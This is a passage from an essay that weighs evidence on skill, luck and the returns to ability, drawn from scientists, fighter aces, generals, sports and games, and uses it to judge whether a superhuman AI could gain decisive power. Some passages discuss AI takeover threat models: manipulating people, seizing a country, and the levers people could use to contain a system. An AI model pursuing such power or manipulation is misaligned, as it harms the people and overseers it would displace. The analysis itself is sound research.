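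Shockley thought laboratory managers should hire the most productive researchers even at higher pay, because the best researcher might earn 50 to 100% more than the average one while producing ten times as much. If he was right, wages like those in the Swedish and Finnish studies greatly understate how much the most able people produce. That also supports the weak-returns objection in one respect, since even someone who produces ten times as much may get only a small part of the reward.

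### Whether ordinary jobs have heavy tails

Heavy-tailed performance may not be limited to scientists and fighter pilots. In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) argue that individual performance has a heavy tail in most fields. They tested whether a normal curve or a power law better fitted each of 198 samples, which covered 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. (Under a power law such as Lotka's, the number of people falls as a fixed power of their output.) The largest part of the analysis covers 490,185 researchers who published in the five leading journals of each of 54 fields between 2000 and mid-2009. The power law fitted better in every field.

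On a measure of misfit where zero is perfect, the power law averaged 23,888 and the normal curve more than 44 trillion. A handful of very prolific authors is enough to produce a number that large, because a normal curve makes anyone ten SDs above the mean practically impossible. The result is good evidence that the normal curve is wrong, but much weaker evidence for the power law, which was compared only with the normal curve.

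Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, reply that the extreme shapes may come from the measures. They list seven conditions a measure must meet to reveal the distribution of job performance, including that it must reflect what people do and combine several kinds of behaviour. A count of papers in five leading journals meets these conditions poorly, because it covers one part of a researcher's job, depends on editors' decisions, and leaves out everyone who never published in those journals.

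O'Boyle and Aguinis have a similar objection to supervisors' ratings, which they excluded because firms often tell supervisors to spread their ratings along a bell curve, and researchers then remove or adjust outliers. Each side therefore believes that the other's measures create the shape they appear to reveal. Ratings also measure conduct rather than results, so a sales manager may get a bell curve by rating how well employees work and a heavy tail by adding up each employee's sales. Results probably matter more than conduct for the debate about AI.

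Aguinis later gave up the claim that power laws are the usual pattern. In *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (2017), Joo, Aguinis and Bradley compared how well seven distributions fit 229 samples, which covered about 625,000 people, from film directors to bank tellers and electrical wirers. In 75% of the samples, a distribution with an exponentially falling tail fit best. Such a distribution concentrates output among top performers much less than many power laws do. In their example of an extreme power law, the top 10% of performers account for 99.5% of all output. In a simple exponential distribution, the top 10% account for about a third.

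Joo and colleagues link each shape to a process that could produce it. Power laws come from rare, enormous jumps in output, and lognormal distributions come from feedback, in which past output increases future output. They attribute exponential tails to people who accumulate output at different steady rates, such as a salesperson who closes three deals a week while a colleague closes one. If they are right, stable differences between people explain most of these samples better than feedback or rare jumps do. But they acknowledge that the same shape can usually arise in several ways, so it is only indirect evidence about causes. It also doesn't show whether the faster workers are more intelligent, better trained or more motivated.

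### What happens when a star scientist dies

A scientist with hundreds of papers may have caused important discoveries or may have run a laboratory where they would have happened anyway. Economists have tried to distinguish these cases by studying unexpected deaths. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) followed the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died prematurely. The co-authors' quality-adjusted publication rates fell by 5 to 8% on average and stayed lower. The drop was largest for co-authors who worked on ideas close to the star's, while having worked in the same place mattered less. This suggests that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas more than access to equipment or introductions.

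The loss of 5 to 8% is small for each co-author, who had other colleagues, but a star has many co-authors. If 50 co-authors each lost 6%, the total would equal the work of three average co-authors. The star's own future papers are also lost.

Other researchers may also fill the gap. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied how 452 such deaths affected the scientists' whole fields. Former collaborators published less in the field afterwards, but people who had never worked with the star published about 8% more, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. These outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge the star's leadership while the star was alive.

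Eminent scientists therefore influence their fields partly by keeping other people's ideas out. This is one of the few findings in this literature about something like power. It fits Patel's view that power comes from standing and trust, because an equally able scientist without the reputation could hardly have discouraged anyone.

Inventors also depend on each other. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) uses American patent and tax records to study the co-inventors of people who died early. Eight years after the death, these co-inventors earned about 4% less than comparable inventors and had about 15% fewer patents, weighted by citations. The loss may have more to do with the partnership than with the talent of the person who died, because teams take years to learn to work together.

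All these studies measure the effect of removing one person from a community of similar people, some of whom can take over the work. Removing one chess grandmaster would also have little effect on chess. The studies provide little evidence about the effect of adding someone far more able than everyone else, whom nobody could replace.

### A stable factor and luck in scientific careers

*Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) separates personal differences from luck by looking at the order of scientists' papers. The researchers found that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to be the first, the last or any other, whereas a creative peak would tend to place it at a particular point in the sequence. Scientists more often have their greatest success early in their careers only because they publish more papers then.

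The model built on this finding is

impact of a paper = Q × p

Here p is luck, which varies from paper to paper and has the same distribution for every scientist. Q is a personal factor that stays roughly constant throughout a career. A scientist with a high Q tends to turn any idea, good or bad, into a more cited paper. A paper's impact is its number of citations over ten years.

Suppose one physicist has twice the Q of another, and luck often multiplies or divides a paper's citations by nearly three (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). The physicist with the higher Q then gets more citations on the next paper about 69% of the time, and more in total over 50 papers each about 99% of the time. So a single famous discovery is poor evidence of exceptional ability, and a long series of highly cited papers is better evidence of *something* lasting about the scientist. This is another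 problem with Chollet's use of Watson.

Q need not measure intelligence. It is calculated from citations, so a scientist with a famous name, a rich laboratory or a fashionable topic will also have a high Q. If such advantages arrive early and persist, the model can't distinguish them from talent. But because Q doesn't grow during a scientist's career, the model does count against explanations in which feedback continually raises the scientist's impact.

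### Could the Red Baron have been lucky?

During the Manhattan Project, Enrico Fermi asked General Leslie Groves what made a general great. Groves said a great general was one who won five battles in a row, and estimated that three generals in a hundred managed it. Fermi replied that if every battle were a coin toss, one general in 32 would win five in a row, which is also about three in a hundred.

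Simkin and Roychowdhury apply the same reasoning to the German fighter pilots. Winning 80 coin tosses in a row is practically impossible, but the pilots won far more than half of their recorded fights. They had 6,759 credited victories and only 810 defeats, in which a pilot was killed, fatally wounded or captured. The ratio is so high partly because some victories were credited twice and the Germans mostly fought over their own territory, often against weaker aircraft. If every pilot had the same 10.7% risk of defeat in each recorded fight, the probability of 80 straight victories was 0.893⁸⁰, or about one in 8,500. With 2,894 pilots, there was a 29% chance that at least one would succeed.

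This calculation overstates how much luck can explain, because it assumes that every pilot fights until he loses. Under that assumption, 57% of pilots would have become aces, more than four times the actual share. In fact, over 800 pilots never scored a victory and were never wounded or defeated, and many others joined shortly before the war ended.

Simkin and Roychowdhury therefore also estimated how much the pilots differed in skill. About 25% of pilots with a recorded first fight lost it. The loss rate fell to 7% by the fifth fight and levelled off near 3% after about ten. Either the weaker pilots had died or the survivors had learned, and the data don't show which. If each pilot's risk of losing a fight never changed, Richthofen's was most likely 2.5%. About 27% of pilots had a risk that low, so Simkin and Roychowdhury conclude that he was only in the top quarter or so and that the top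 aces owed their scores mostly to luck.

But the same numbers show a very large effect of skill:

| Risk of defeat per fight | Chance of winning 80 in a row |
|---|---|
| 25% (average in first fights) | about 1 in 7 billion |
| 10.7% (average over all recorded fights) | about 1 in 8,500 |
| 2.5% (Richthofen's most likely risk) | about 1 in 8 |

Luck may well have determined which of several hundred good pilots became the top ace, but an average beginner had no realistic chance. A pilot's advantage compounds over a long streak, as it does in Shockley's product. Cutting the risk of defeat in each fight from 10.7% to 2.5% makes a streak of 80 victories more than a thousand times as likely.

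Luck and estimated skill do not fully explain Richthofen's 80 victories. If the roughly 780 pilots with his risk of defeat had all kept fighting until they lost, about 100 would have reached 80 victories. Only he did, so most of the others must have had far fewer fights. Some lacked time or a good aircraft. But pilots who were better at finding opponents, or more eager to attack them, would also have had more fights, and the estimate of skill leaves this out. The records may also favour famous pilots. When two pilots claimed the same aircraft, the credit sometimes went to the one with the higher rank or score, though nobody has shown that this was common.

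### Ranking commanders

Commanders' records bear more directly on the question about power than pilots' records do, but they are harder to interpret. The best-known attempt to rank commanders is Ethan Arsht's *Napoleon Was the Best General Ever, and the Math Proves It* (2017). Arsht took 3,580 battles and 6,619 generals from Wikipedia and adapted a method from baseball. He used the sizes of the two armies to estimate the chance that an ordinary general would have won each battle, then credited the actual commander with the difference between the result and that estimate. Napoleon came first, with over 16 more victories than an ordinary general would have won in his 43 battles. Julius Caesar came second, with fewer than half as many extra victories.

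Because the ranking uses a total, a good general who fought often ranks above an equally good one who fought less. Alexander the Great won all nine of his listed battles but ranks far below Napoleon, mainly because there were only nine. Career length also depends partly on success, since a general who loses early may be dead or dismissed before his tenth battle. The method credits the general with everything that army size doesn't explain, including better weapons, training, supplies and subordinates. Napoleon was also head of state for much of his career and could choose many of his wars. The battles on Wikipedia are mostly those that historians found interesting, and a commander who made an enemy surrender without fighting gets no credit for it.

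Even a perfect ranking of commanders would measure only victory in battle, which does not always bring lasting power. Napoleon died a prisoner on Saint Helena. His career is good evidence that an exceptional commander can gain immense power for a time, and that a coalition of less gifted opponents can take it away. Neither he nor his opponents took an intelligence test, so we can infer little from his career about how much of his success came from cognitive ability.

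### Steep returns or a wide range

On one reading, heavy tails support the narrow-range reply. *Chess players' fame versus their merit* (2015) reports that chess ratings roughly follow a bell curve, while the distribution of fighter aces' victories falls off roughly exponentially. It attributes the difference to chance, which affects a pilot's score but not a chess rating. Moderate differences in skill can therefore lead to very unequal records. If Shockley's model is also right, differences that look small on any single task can multiply output many times. A machine somewhat better than the best human at every step of research could then produce far more than that human.

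The other reading is that humans differ enormously. AI Impacts argues that the range from mediocre ability to genius is many times larger than the range below mediocre, citing Shockley's data and the disputed claim that the best programmers are ten times as productive as the worst. These scientists and programmers were all good enough to enter their professions, so the gap across the whole population should be even wider. But much of that gap may again come from practice, or from qualities such as persistence.

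These two readings are the same model written in different notation, so data on output can't decide between them. A defender of the narrow-range reply therefore can't claim both that humans are nearly equal in ability and that the gap between Einstein and an ordinary physicist shows how much further ability can go, unless both claims use the same scale. A critic has a similar problem, because if humans differ fiftyfold in what they achieve, the ablest people already show the effects of large differences, and in science those effects are considerable.

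High individual output does not amount to dominance. Richthofen scored 1.2% of German fighter pilots' victories, and Germany lost the war. Lotka's 6% of authors are thousands of competing people, each of whom writes no more than a tiny part of the literature. Copying would change this for machines. If all 2,894 pilots had been as successful as the 75 best, who averaged about 31 victories each, they would have shot down 13 times as many aircraft. The Allies would have run out of aircraft long before that, so the returns to copying an exceptional pilot depend on the number of targets, whereas unsolved scientific problems are less likely to run out.

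## Skill and luck in competitive outcomes

Fighter pilots who lost a fight seldom fought again, so estimates of how much of an ace's success came from luck are rough. Sports teams play each other many times, which lets statisticians work out how much of the difference between teams comes from skill.

### Splitting the variance of results

Variance is the square of the SD. If skill and luck are independent of each other,

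variance of results = variance of skill + variance of luck

Skill here means anything that makes a competitor reliably better, and luck means everything that varies from one contest to the next. This is the earlier model of ability plus noise, except that we can calculate the noise from repeated contests instead of assuming it. If every game were a fair coin toss, a team's wins over n games would have a variance of n/4. Subtracting this from the variance of the teams' actual wins leaves the variance of skill.

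Palmer (2017), in *Calculating Skill and Luck in Major League Baseball*, applies this to the top North American baseball league, in which 30 teams play 162 games each per season. These are the figures for 2011 to 2016:

| | SD (wins per season) | Variance | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual results | 10.95 | 119.9 | 100% |
| Luck, √(162/4) | 6.36 | 40.5 | 34% |
| Skill (the remainder) | 8.91 | 79.4 | 66% |

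A team whose skill is one SD above average should therefore win about 90 games (55.5%) instead of 81. With skill differences of this size, a team's skill accounts for about 1% of the variance in single games, 8% over seven games and half over 81 games. Over ten full seasons it would account for 95%, if each team's skill stayed the same for that long.

The same calculation can be used to estimate how much of a good record is due to skill. *Quantifying luck vs. skill in sports* (2014), a post on a statistics blog, reprints Phil Birnbaum's explanation of a rule used by Tom Tango, another baseball statistician. Tango adds 74 imaginary games to a team's record, half of them wins, because he estimates that skill and luck contribute equally after 74 games. A team with 100 wins and 62 losses then has 137 wins and 99 losses, which is equivalent to 94 wins in a 162-game season, so six of its 100 wins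 were probably due to luck.

Palmer's data support this kind of adjustment. In his simulated seasons, teams that won about 90 games had, on average, the skill to win only 86.5. Real teams that won about 90 games won an average of 86.6 the next year. Anyone who studies only winners, in baseball or in politics, should expect them to have been luckier than average.

The method has weaknesses. *Ludometrics* (2018) criticises a similar one by the investment strategist Michael Mauboussin for counting differences in the opponents teams happened to face as differences in skill. *How often does the best team win?* (2017) warns that differences in season length can also make comparisons of win percentages between sports invalid. For example, luck made up 42% of the variance in American football season results from 2010 to 2015, more than in baseball, but football teams played only 16 games a season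 in those years. In a single game, differences in skill matter much more in football than in baseball.

### Luck among near-equals

Palmer's figures go back to the nineteenth century, and luck's share of the variance has grown a great deal since 1901.

| Years | SD of luck (wins) | SD of skill (wins) | Luck's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1901–1910 | 6.07 | 15.33 | 14% |
| 1951–1960 | 6.20 | 11.95 | 21% |
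| 1981–1990 | 6.25 | 7.78 | 39% |
| 2011–2016 | 6.36 | 8.91 | 34% |

The amount of luck has hardly changed, but it accounts for a larger share of the variation in results because the teams have become more evenly matched. A team as far ahead of its rivals as the best teams were in 1905 would still win just as often, though someone who compared only today's teams might conclude that skill matters less now.

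*Luck is Hard to Beat* (2017) covers 1,503 seasons of basketball, football, volleyball and handball, and calculates what percentage of teams a league would have to remove before the results among the rest looked like pure luck. The remaining teams would still be far better than a team of beginners.

Luck matters even more in knockout rounds between good teams. A team that wins 55% of its games against an opponent wins a best-of-seven series about 61% of the time. When Palmer simulated seasons ending in eight-team playoffs, the best team won the championship only 22% of the time.

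Even if ability has weak returns among elites, a much larger gap in ability could therefore have a large effect. In the earlier model, a contestant who leads by one unit of ability wins 59% of contests, and one who leads by ten units wins 99%. If the last few candidates for high office are about equally good overall, luck will largely decide which of them wins, and the result tells us little about how a much better candidate would do.

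A critic can reply that we would see the same weak effect if politics left little room for skill. We can't rule this out by splitting the variance in outcomes between skill and luck, because skill's share is small either when competitors are alike or when their differences hardly affect the result. We would have to see how someone from far outside the group performs.

### Chess, poker and other games on one scale

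Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2020), in *Measuring skill and chance in games*, compare how much skill matters in different games. They gave every player an Elo rating, tuning the rating system for each game to predict results as accurately as possible. They then measured how much the ratings varied among players with at least 25 matches. In a game of pure chance, past results don't predict future ones, so all players would have nearly the same rating.

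Many courts treat a game as gambling if it depends "predominantly" on chance. To define "predominantly" precisely, researchers replaced a random half of 4.25 million real chess results with coin flips. They call this imaginary game "50%-chess".

| Game | SD of ratings | Chance that a player 1 SD better wins | Chance that the 99th percentile beats the 1st | Matches needed for skill to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
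| Go | 279 | 83% | 99.9% | 1 |
| Tennis | 219 | 78% | 99.7% | 1 |
| Chess | 172 | 73% | 99.3% | 3 |
| 50%-chess | 45 | 56% | 79% | 27 |
| Backgammon | 25 | 54% | 69% | 89 |
| Two-player poker | 23 | 53% | 67% | 105 |
| Crazy Eights, a card game | 15 | 52% | 60% | 239 |

The last column gives the number of matches a player who is one SD better must play to have a 75% chance of winning more than half of them. By this measure, poker involves about as much skill as chess would if coin flips decided three quarters of the games. The chess percentages count a draw as half a win.

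Yet some people make a living from poker, and one of the three researchers paid for his studies that way. A small advantage in each match is enough for professionals because, as Duersch and colleagues explain, they play a huge number of matches, often several at once, and look for weak opponents. The average skill gap between two opponents is 1.3 standard deviations in poker but only 0.7 in chess, where players usually meet people of similar strength.

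A game's position on the scale depends on its players as well as its rules. If everyone who played chess were equally good, chess would look like a game of chance. Lambrecht found in a separate analysis that poker ratings vary less at higher stakes, although the rules are the same, probably because weak players avoid expensive tables or soon run out of money there. If weak competitors in politics drop out in a similar way, results at the top will look more random than they would if anyone could take part.

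The row for 50%-chess also shows a risk of extrapolating. The Elo formula gives a player at the 99th percentile an expected score of 79% against one at the 1st, but even a perfect player would average only 75%, by winning all the real chess games, which are half the total, and half of the coin flips. The formula assumes that a large enough lead in skill always overcomes luck. This is true if luck is like a player's occasional bad day, but not if chance alone decides some games.

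### Quality and success in a music market

In cultural markets, success depends on other people's choices, and people copy each other. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested how far this copying can separate success from quality. Its 14,341 participants, mostly teenagers, used a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked.

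Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers used each song's popularity in this independent group as the measure of its quality. They assigned everyone else at random to one of eight "worlds", where participants could also see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds started with the same songs and no downloads, so each was a separate run of the same process.

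The worlds produced different hits. Better songs did better on average. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Success was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. In a second experiment, the website strengthened the influence of other people's choices by listing the songs in order of popularity. Success became more unequal and harder to predict.

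This is strong evidence that success can be heavy-tailed even when quality isn't. Because the worlds differed only by chance, even someone who knew everything about the songs and the listeners couldn't have predicted which song would win in a particular world. Salganik and colleagues conclude that predictability has limits "irrespective of how much skill or information one has". They expect social influence to be stronger in real markets, where advertising and reviews add to it.

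But no one in this market was working to promote the songs. A record company could watch which of its songs took off early and promote those, or try to fake early downloads. The experiment tested whether anyone could predict success, but an actor who wants power may only need to influence events as they unfold.

### Luck that skill can remove

Baseball statisticians call the random part of a team's results luck, but some of it may only be ignorance of the causes. In the comments on the blog post, one reader points out that even a coin toss isn't random, because a coin thrown the same way twice lands on the same side. Another replies that statisticians use "luck" for variation that nobody can eliminate in practice.

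For the debate about AI, we need to separate luck that more skill could remove from uncertainty that nobody could remove. Chess has no dice, but two equally strong players each win some games because both sometimes overlook something. This feels like luck to them, but a much stronger player removes nearly all of it. In poker, a better player can infer more from an opponent's bets, but no honest player can know the next card. If most of the luck in human affairs is like the luck in chess, studies of people overstate how much of it a superhuman system would face, but if most of it is like the next card, the system would face about as much as we do.

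Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to estimate both kinds for messages on Twitter. They write success as

success = f(skill) + luck

where skill covers every lasting quality of a message and its sender. The best possible forecaster would know everyone's skill and the function f exactly. The share of the variance in success that such a forecaster could explain, R², would be 1 if only skill mattered and 0 if only luck did.

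They then tried to predict how often users would pass on a link, using 852 million messages that 51 million users posted in February 2015. The content of the link explained less than 5% of the variance, while basic facts about the sender, such as the number of followers, explained about 20%. The best model used all the available information, including the sender's past success, and explained 48%. Past success alone did almost as well as all the other information combined, which suggests that more data of the same kind would help little.

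To estimate how well a perfect forecaster could do, researchers simulated 8 billion messages spreading through a network of 7 million users. When every message was equally infectious, someone with perfect knowledge of the network and the message could explain 93% of the variance in how far messages spread. When infectiousness varied by 15% between messages, this fell to 60%, because the more infectious messages spread further and far less predictably. Small errors in the forecaster's estimates of infectiousness lowered it further.

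If 60% is close to the true limit, even a perfect mind would be only moderately better than the 2015 model at forecasting which messages succeed. The exact limit is uncertain because the simulation greatly simplifies how people pass on messages, and because R² is sensitive to a few enormous successes. The limit also applies only to forecasts made before a message starts to spread. Martin and colleagues note that forecasts usually become much better after the forecaster sees a message's early results, because early success tends to continue.

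### Chaos and the length of plans

Barak and Edelman make a similar argument about the affairs of companies and countries, using weather forecasting as an analogy. Sophisticated computer forecasts are much better than simple ones for the next few days, but further ahead the advantage shrinks until no forecast beats a rule of thumb such as the seasonal average. They expect that extra ability in human affairs likewise helps most over moderate periods and hardly at all over long ones. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to ignore questions that are too easy or hopelessly hard and to work on those in a "Goldilocks zone" between them, where effort helps.

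The reason is that small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system. Suppose our error in measuring the present doubles every day, and a forecast becomes useless once the error is about 1,000 times its initial size. Forecasts then work for ten days. Someone who measured the present 1,000 times more precisely could forecast 20 days ahead before reaching the same error, and measuring it a million times more precisely would give 30 days. Each further ten days requires another thousandfold improvement, so more ability still helps, but by less and less.

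If human affairs are like this, the narrow-range reply doesn't help much, because a mind far outside the human range would foresee events only somewhat further ahead than we do. A government would gain little from ten extra days of foresight but a great deal from ten extra years. How much further such a mind could see depends on how fast errors grow in politics and business, which nobody has measured. Barak and Edelman say in a footnote that they don't mean "chaotic" in its full technical sense.

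A plan also doesn't need to foresee everything. A general can react to each day's reports, and reacting better is an advantage even if neither side knows what will happen next month. One reader of the essay objects that an AI needs only one long-range plan that works, while the argument has to rule out all of them. This overstates what Barak and Edelman have to prove, since they claim only that such plans are unlikely to give AI a great advantage. But the reader is right that unpredictability on average doesn't exclude a few predictable opportunities. Tests of how well AI systems forecast real events, described in a later section, are more direct evidence on this than the weather is.

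### Small edges and repeated contests

Defenders of the narrow-range reply can accept that luck dominates single contests, because small advantages add up over many contests. If the better competitor wins each contest 59% of the time and luck is independent across contests, that competitor wins a best-of-101 series about 97% of the time. The expected lead grows in proportion to the number of contests, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number.

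| Chance of winning one contest | Best of 11 | Best of 101 | Best of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53.3% (poker, 1 SD better) | 59% | 75% | 98% |
| 59% | 73% | 97% | over 99.9% |

The critic's best answer is that power seldom comes from a long series of independent contests. An American president can win only two elections, most countries fight few major wars in a generation, and most people have one career.

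The contests may not be independent either. Suppose half the variance in luck comes from something that affects all 101 contests in the same way, such as a recession. The better competitor's chance of winning the series is then about 63% instead of 97%, and a longer series would hardly improve it. But with a lead of ten units instead of one, the better competitor would still win almost every series.

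An advantage is harder to exploit when a loss can be ruinous. In a best-of-101 series, a competitor can lose 50 times and still win, but a government that loses a war may not exist afterwards. Someone who has a 59% chance of winning each contest and stakes everything each time has only a 0.5% chance of surviving ten contests. Reserves greatly reduce the risk of ruin. A gambler with the same advantage who bets one unit at a time, at even odds, has a 69% chance of eventually going broke if they start with one unit, but only a 3% chance if they start with ten. A newcomer without money or allies is therefore in the most danger at the beginning, however able it is.

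Barak and Edelman raise a related problem about learning. The program AlphaZero could learn chess by trying a move, seeing what followed and returning to the earlier position, but nobody can reset the real world. If each step of a plan has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, only about 37% of attempts get through 100 steps, and fewer than 1% get through 500. A system that learned by trial and error would therefore rarely find out whether its long plans worked.

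Greater ability reduces the risk of ruin only if it can remove the luck. A competitor who wins 99% of all-or-nothing contests survives ten of them about 90% of the time. But if each contest had a 50% chance of being decided by a coin flip, as in 50%-chess, even a perfect player would survive ten only about 6% of the time. Such a player would do better to make many small bets, as poker professionals do. This is a good way to make money, but it is harder to see how anyone could seize a country in small, independent steps, any of which could fail without ruining them.

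## Plateaus and thresholds beyond the human range

Premise 3 of the narrow-range reply is that the returns to ability may be as large outside the human range as they are inside it, or larger. They could also stop just above the level of the most able people, or jump at a level that nobody has reached. We can hardly distinguish these possibilities using data about humans.

### Two curves that fit the same people

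In the model of ability plus noise, human ability has an SD of 1 and everything else that affects the outcome has an SD of 3. Suppose that in country A outcomes rise linearly with ability at every level, while in country B they follow the same line up to +3 SD and are flat above it. The two countries have identical returns for all but one person in 740. But an agent at +10 SD beats an average person about 99% of the time in A and only 76% of the time in B. If B had the world's population, about 11 million people there would do as well as the agent on average.

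A researcher could try to study those 11 million people, whose average ability is 3.28. Their average outcome is therefore 3.28 in A and 3.00 in B. Detecting a gap of 0.28 through so much noise requires about 450 of them, if a gap of twice the random error counts as enough. To find that many, the researcher has to test about 330,000 people. The Finnish and Norwegian studies of earnings were that large, but their tests couldn't distinguish among the most able people. If outcomes level off at a higher level of ability, the study soon becomes impossible.

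| Where outcomes level off | People alive above that level | People to test before the plateau shows | Chance that an agent at +10 SD beats an average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 SD | 11 million | 330,000 | 76% |
| +4 SD | 250,000 | 22 million | 83% |
| +5 SD | 2,300 | 3.6 billion | 88% |
| +6 SD | 8 | 1.5 trillion | 92% |
| Never | – | – | 99% |

A jump in returns would be just as easy to miss. If outcomes rose ten times as steeply with intelligence above +7 SD, probably no one alive would be intelligent enough to benefit.

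The human range depends on how our brains evolved, while a plateau would depend on the task. It would therefore be a coincidence if a plateau began just above the ablest people, which is a general reason to doubt that one does. Anyone who expects a plateau there needs to explain why, and critics have tried to do so.

### Tasks with a ceiling

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson describe two kinds of task that can leave little room for improvement above the human level. Some tasks, like noughts and crosses, are so easy that people already do them almost perfectly. Others are so hard that no mind could do them well, such as forecasting the weather a month ahead, which is infeasible because weather is chaotic.

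Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, also points to tasks where people have already achieved most of the possible value. She suggests that forks are about 95% as good as they can be. A machine might improve them twice as fast as human designers do, but it couldn't make one twice as good.

Chess shows how gains shrink near a ceiling. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Suppose an engine draws nine games in ten against a perfect player and loses the tenth. It scores 45%, so the perfect player is only about 35 Elo points stronger, and the engine could gain no more than that by improving. Human players, however, are far below the ceiling and lose to today's engines almost every time. A ceiling keeps people competitive with machines only in a game like draughts, where the best human was already close to it.

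For some tasks the limit is computation. With the best known methods, certain logical puzzles can take twice as long to solve for each extra variable. A mind that worked a million times faster could handle only about 20 more variables in the same time, because doubling 20 times multiplies by about a million. *How Smart Are Humans?*, a forum essay discussed below, uses such problems to argue that no amount of cleverness is certain to help with every task.

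Researchers have proved some of these limits and only conjectured others. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a conjecture about how fast any algorithm can solve a problem of this kind, and computer scientists had long assumed it was true. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI announced a disproof in October 2026 and released it for experts to examine. If the disproof is right, a limit that people might have cited against superhuman AI does not exist.

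Grace also lists tasks with a lot of room to improve on human performance. In some, speed matters and thinking is the slowest part. In others, humans use obviously poor methods. For example, we can hold only a few digits in our heads, and she catches herself reasoning about the economy with intuitions about flowing water. She guesses that there is plenty of room for improvement overall.

Contests are the hardest to classify, and most struggles for power are contests. A better competitor keeps winning for as long as the opponent is worse, so there is no level at which more ability stops helping. But the prize may not grow with ability. Grace imagines brilliant virtual prosecutors facing brilliant virtual defence lawyers, with the courts convicting about as many people as before. A machine could therefore beat every human in such a contest and still gain no more than a human winner did, though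 that prize could be as large as control of a government.

Persuasion may have a low ceiling. Barak and Edelman point out that greater intelligence is little help in talking a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy. Heninger and Johnson suspect that even a superintelligence couldn't predict some human behaviour, which would make precise, long-term manipulation harder. One of their readers replies that ordinary people manipulate each other all the time without any special ability to predict behaviour. The reader is right that such prediction isn't necessary, but human manipulators often fail, and nobody knows how much of this is due to a lack of skill.

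### Universal minds

The second explanation for a plateau is about minds instead of tasks. Some machines are too simple to carry out certain calculations at all. Once a machine passes a fairly low threshold of complexity, it becomes universal, meaning it can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Barak and Edelman give the example of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each follow a simple rule about their neighbours. With enough cells, such a grid can simulate a machine of any complexity. Past the threshold, what a system can do depends on its total resources and no longer on how complicated each unit is.

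Barak and Edelman think humans passed a similar threshold. Since the scientific revolution, they estimate, the world economy has grown 10,000-fold and the distances we can measure have grown a trillion-fold, although our brains are no better than those of hunter-gatherers. They see no good reason to expect a second transition of this kind. People who fear that AI will take control do expect one, after which machines would be to us as we are to other animals.

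The physicist David Deutsch makes a related claim in *The Beginning of Infinity*. He calls humans universal explainers because he thinks any mind that can create explanations can in principle understand anything that anyone can understand. Some people on internet forums conclude that "superintelligence" is the wrong word for a machine that merely thinks faster, remembers more and copies itself. One of them compares such a machine to a dragster, which is much faster than a bicycle but obeys the same physics, and argues that an expert can explain anything to a motivated learner who has enough time.

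The weak point of the argument that people are universal computers is its assumption of enough time. A person with pencil and paper can compute everything that a chess program can. But if the program examines ten million positions before it moves, a person who works through one position a minute without sleeping will need 19 years to find the same move, and will lose the game on time.

A machine needs a suitable program as well as the ability to run it. Sorting a million names by comparing every name with every other takes about 500 billion comparisons, while a good method takes about 20 million. Any universal computer can run either method, but one that has only the first will be some 25,000 times slower. Universality also can't explain why people differ from each other. If every healthy human mind is universal, something else must make Einstein a better physicist than the village idiot,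 and a machine might have more of it.

So universality doesn't imply a plateau in outcomes. Barak and Edelman themselves say that resources matter above the threshold, and a machine could have more resources than any person. Their conclusion also depends on the claim that the relevant opponent is all of humanity, equipped with its own AI tools.

The forum essay *How Smart Are Humans?* accepts that AI would gain greatly from speed and memory but doubts that its thinking would be of an incomprehensibly higher kind. It predicts "AI geniuses, but not AI gods". A reader replies that a genius who ran 10,000 times faster on 10,000 processors, with instant access to the internet, would *be* a god. If the work divided perfectly among the processors, such a system would do 100 million years of a genius's thinking every year.

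The essay concedes that unchecked AI would end up with most of the power either way. It argues that the distinction still matters because people can limit access to processors, memory and data, and can stop copies from communicating, but have no similar way to control a system that simply reasons much better.

### Chimpanzees and culture

Among animals, greater intelligence brought little power for hundreds of millions of years. As Grace remarks, elephants do not rule gnats. Then one species of ape came to dominate the planet. As Yudkowsky argued, studying chimpanzees would have given little hint of this. The rise of humans is the best precedent for a threshold beyond the present human range, if greater intelligence caused it.

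Grace doubts that it did. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks and furniture from across the ocean. Bob owes his power to the discoveries of millions of other people and to the banks, laws and messages that let them cooperate. Grace says a human-level mind on its own achieves almost nothing, "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes."

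The anthropologist Joseph Henrich is the best-known defender of this view, in his book *The Secret of Our Success*. A 2007 experiment by Esther Herrmann and colleagues supports it. They gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. The children were about as good as the chimpanzees at tasks involving space, quantity and cause, and much better at learning from others. This suggests the human advantage begins with a talent for picking up culture. But children's reasoning keeps developing for many years, so the experiment doesn't show that adults reason no better than chimpanzees.

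*How Smart Are Humans?* proposes that humans are perhaps one and a half times as intelligent as other primates and have an inborn capacity for complex language, which other primates lack. Language would then explain most of the gap between humans and other primates. An animal either has this capacity or doesn't, so machines couldn't make another jump like the one from ape to human by adding more of it.

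A reader objects that communication happens "in the brain not the kidneys", so a talent for language is itself part of intelligence. One relevant case is a young chimpanzee whom the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised alongside their own son in the early 1930s. She never learned to talk, and she could absorb very little of the human culture around her. Alice's brain could absorb that culture, but she has almost nothing to learn from.

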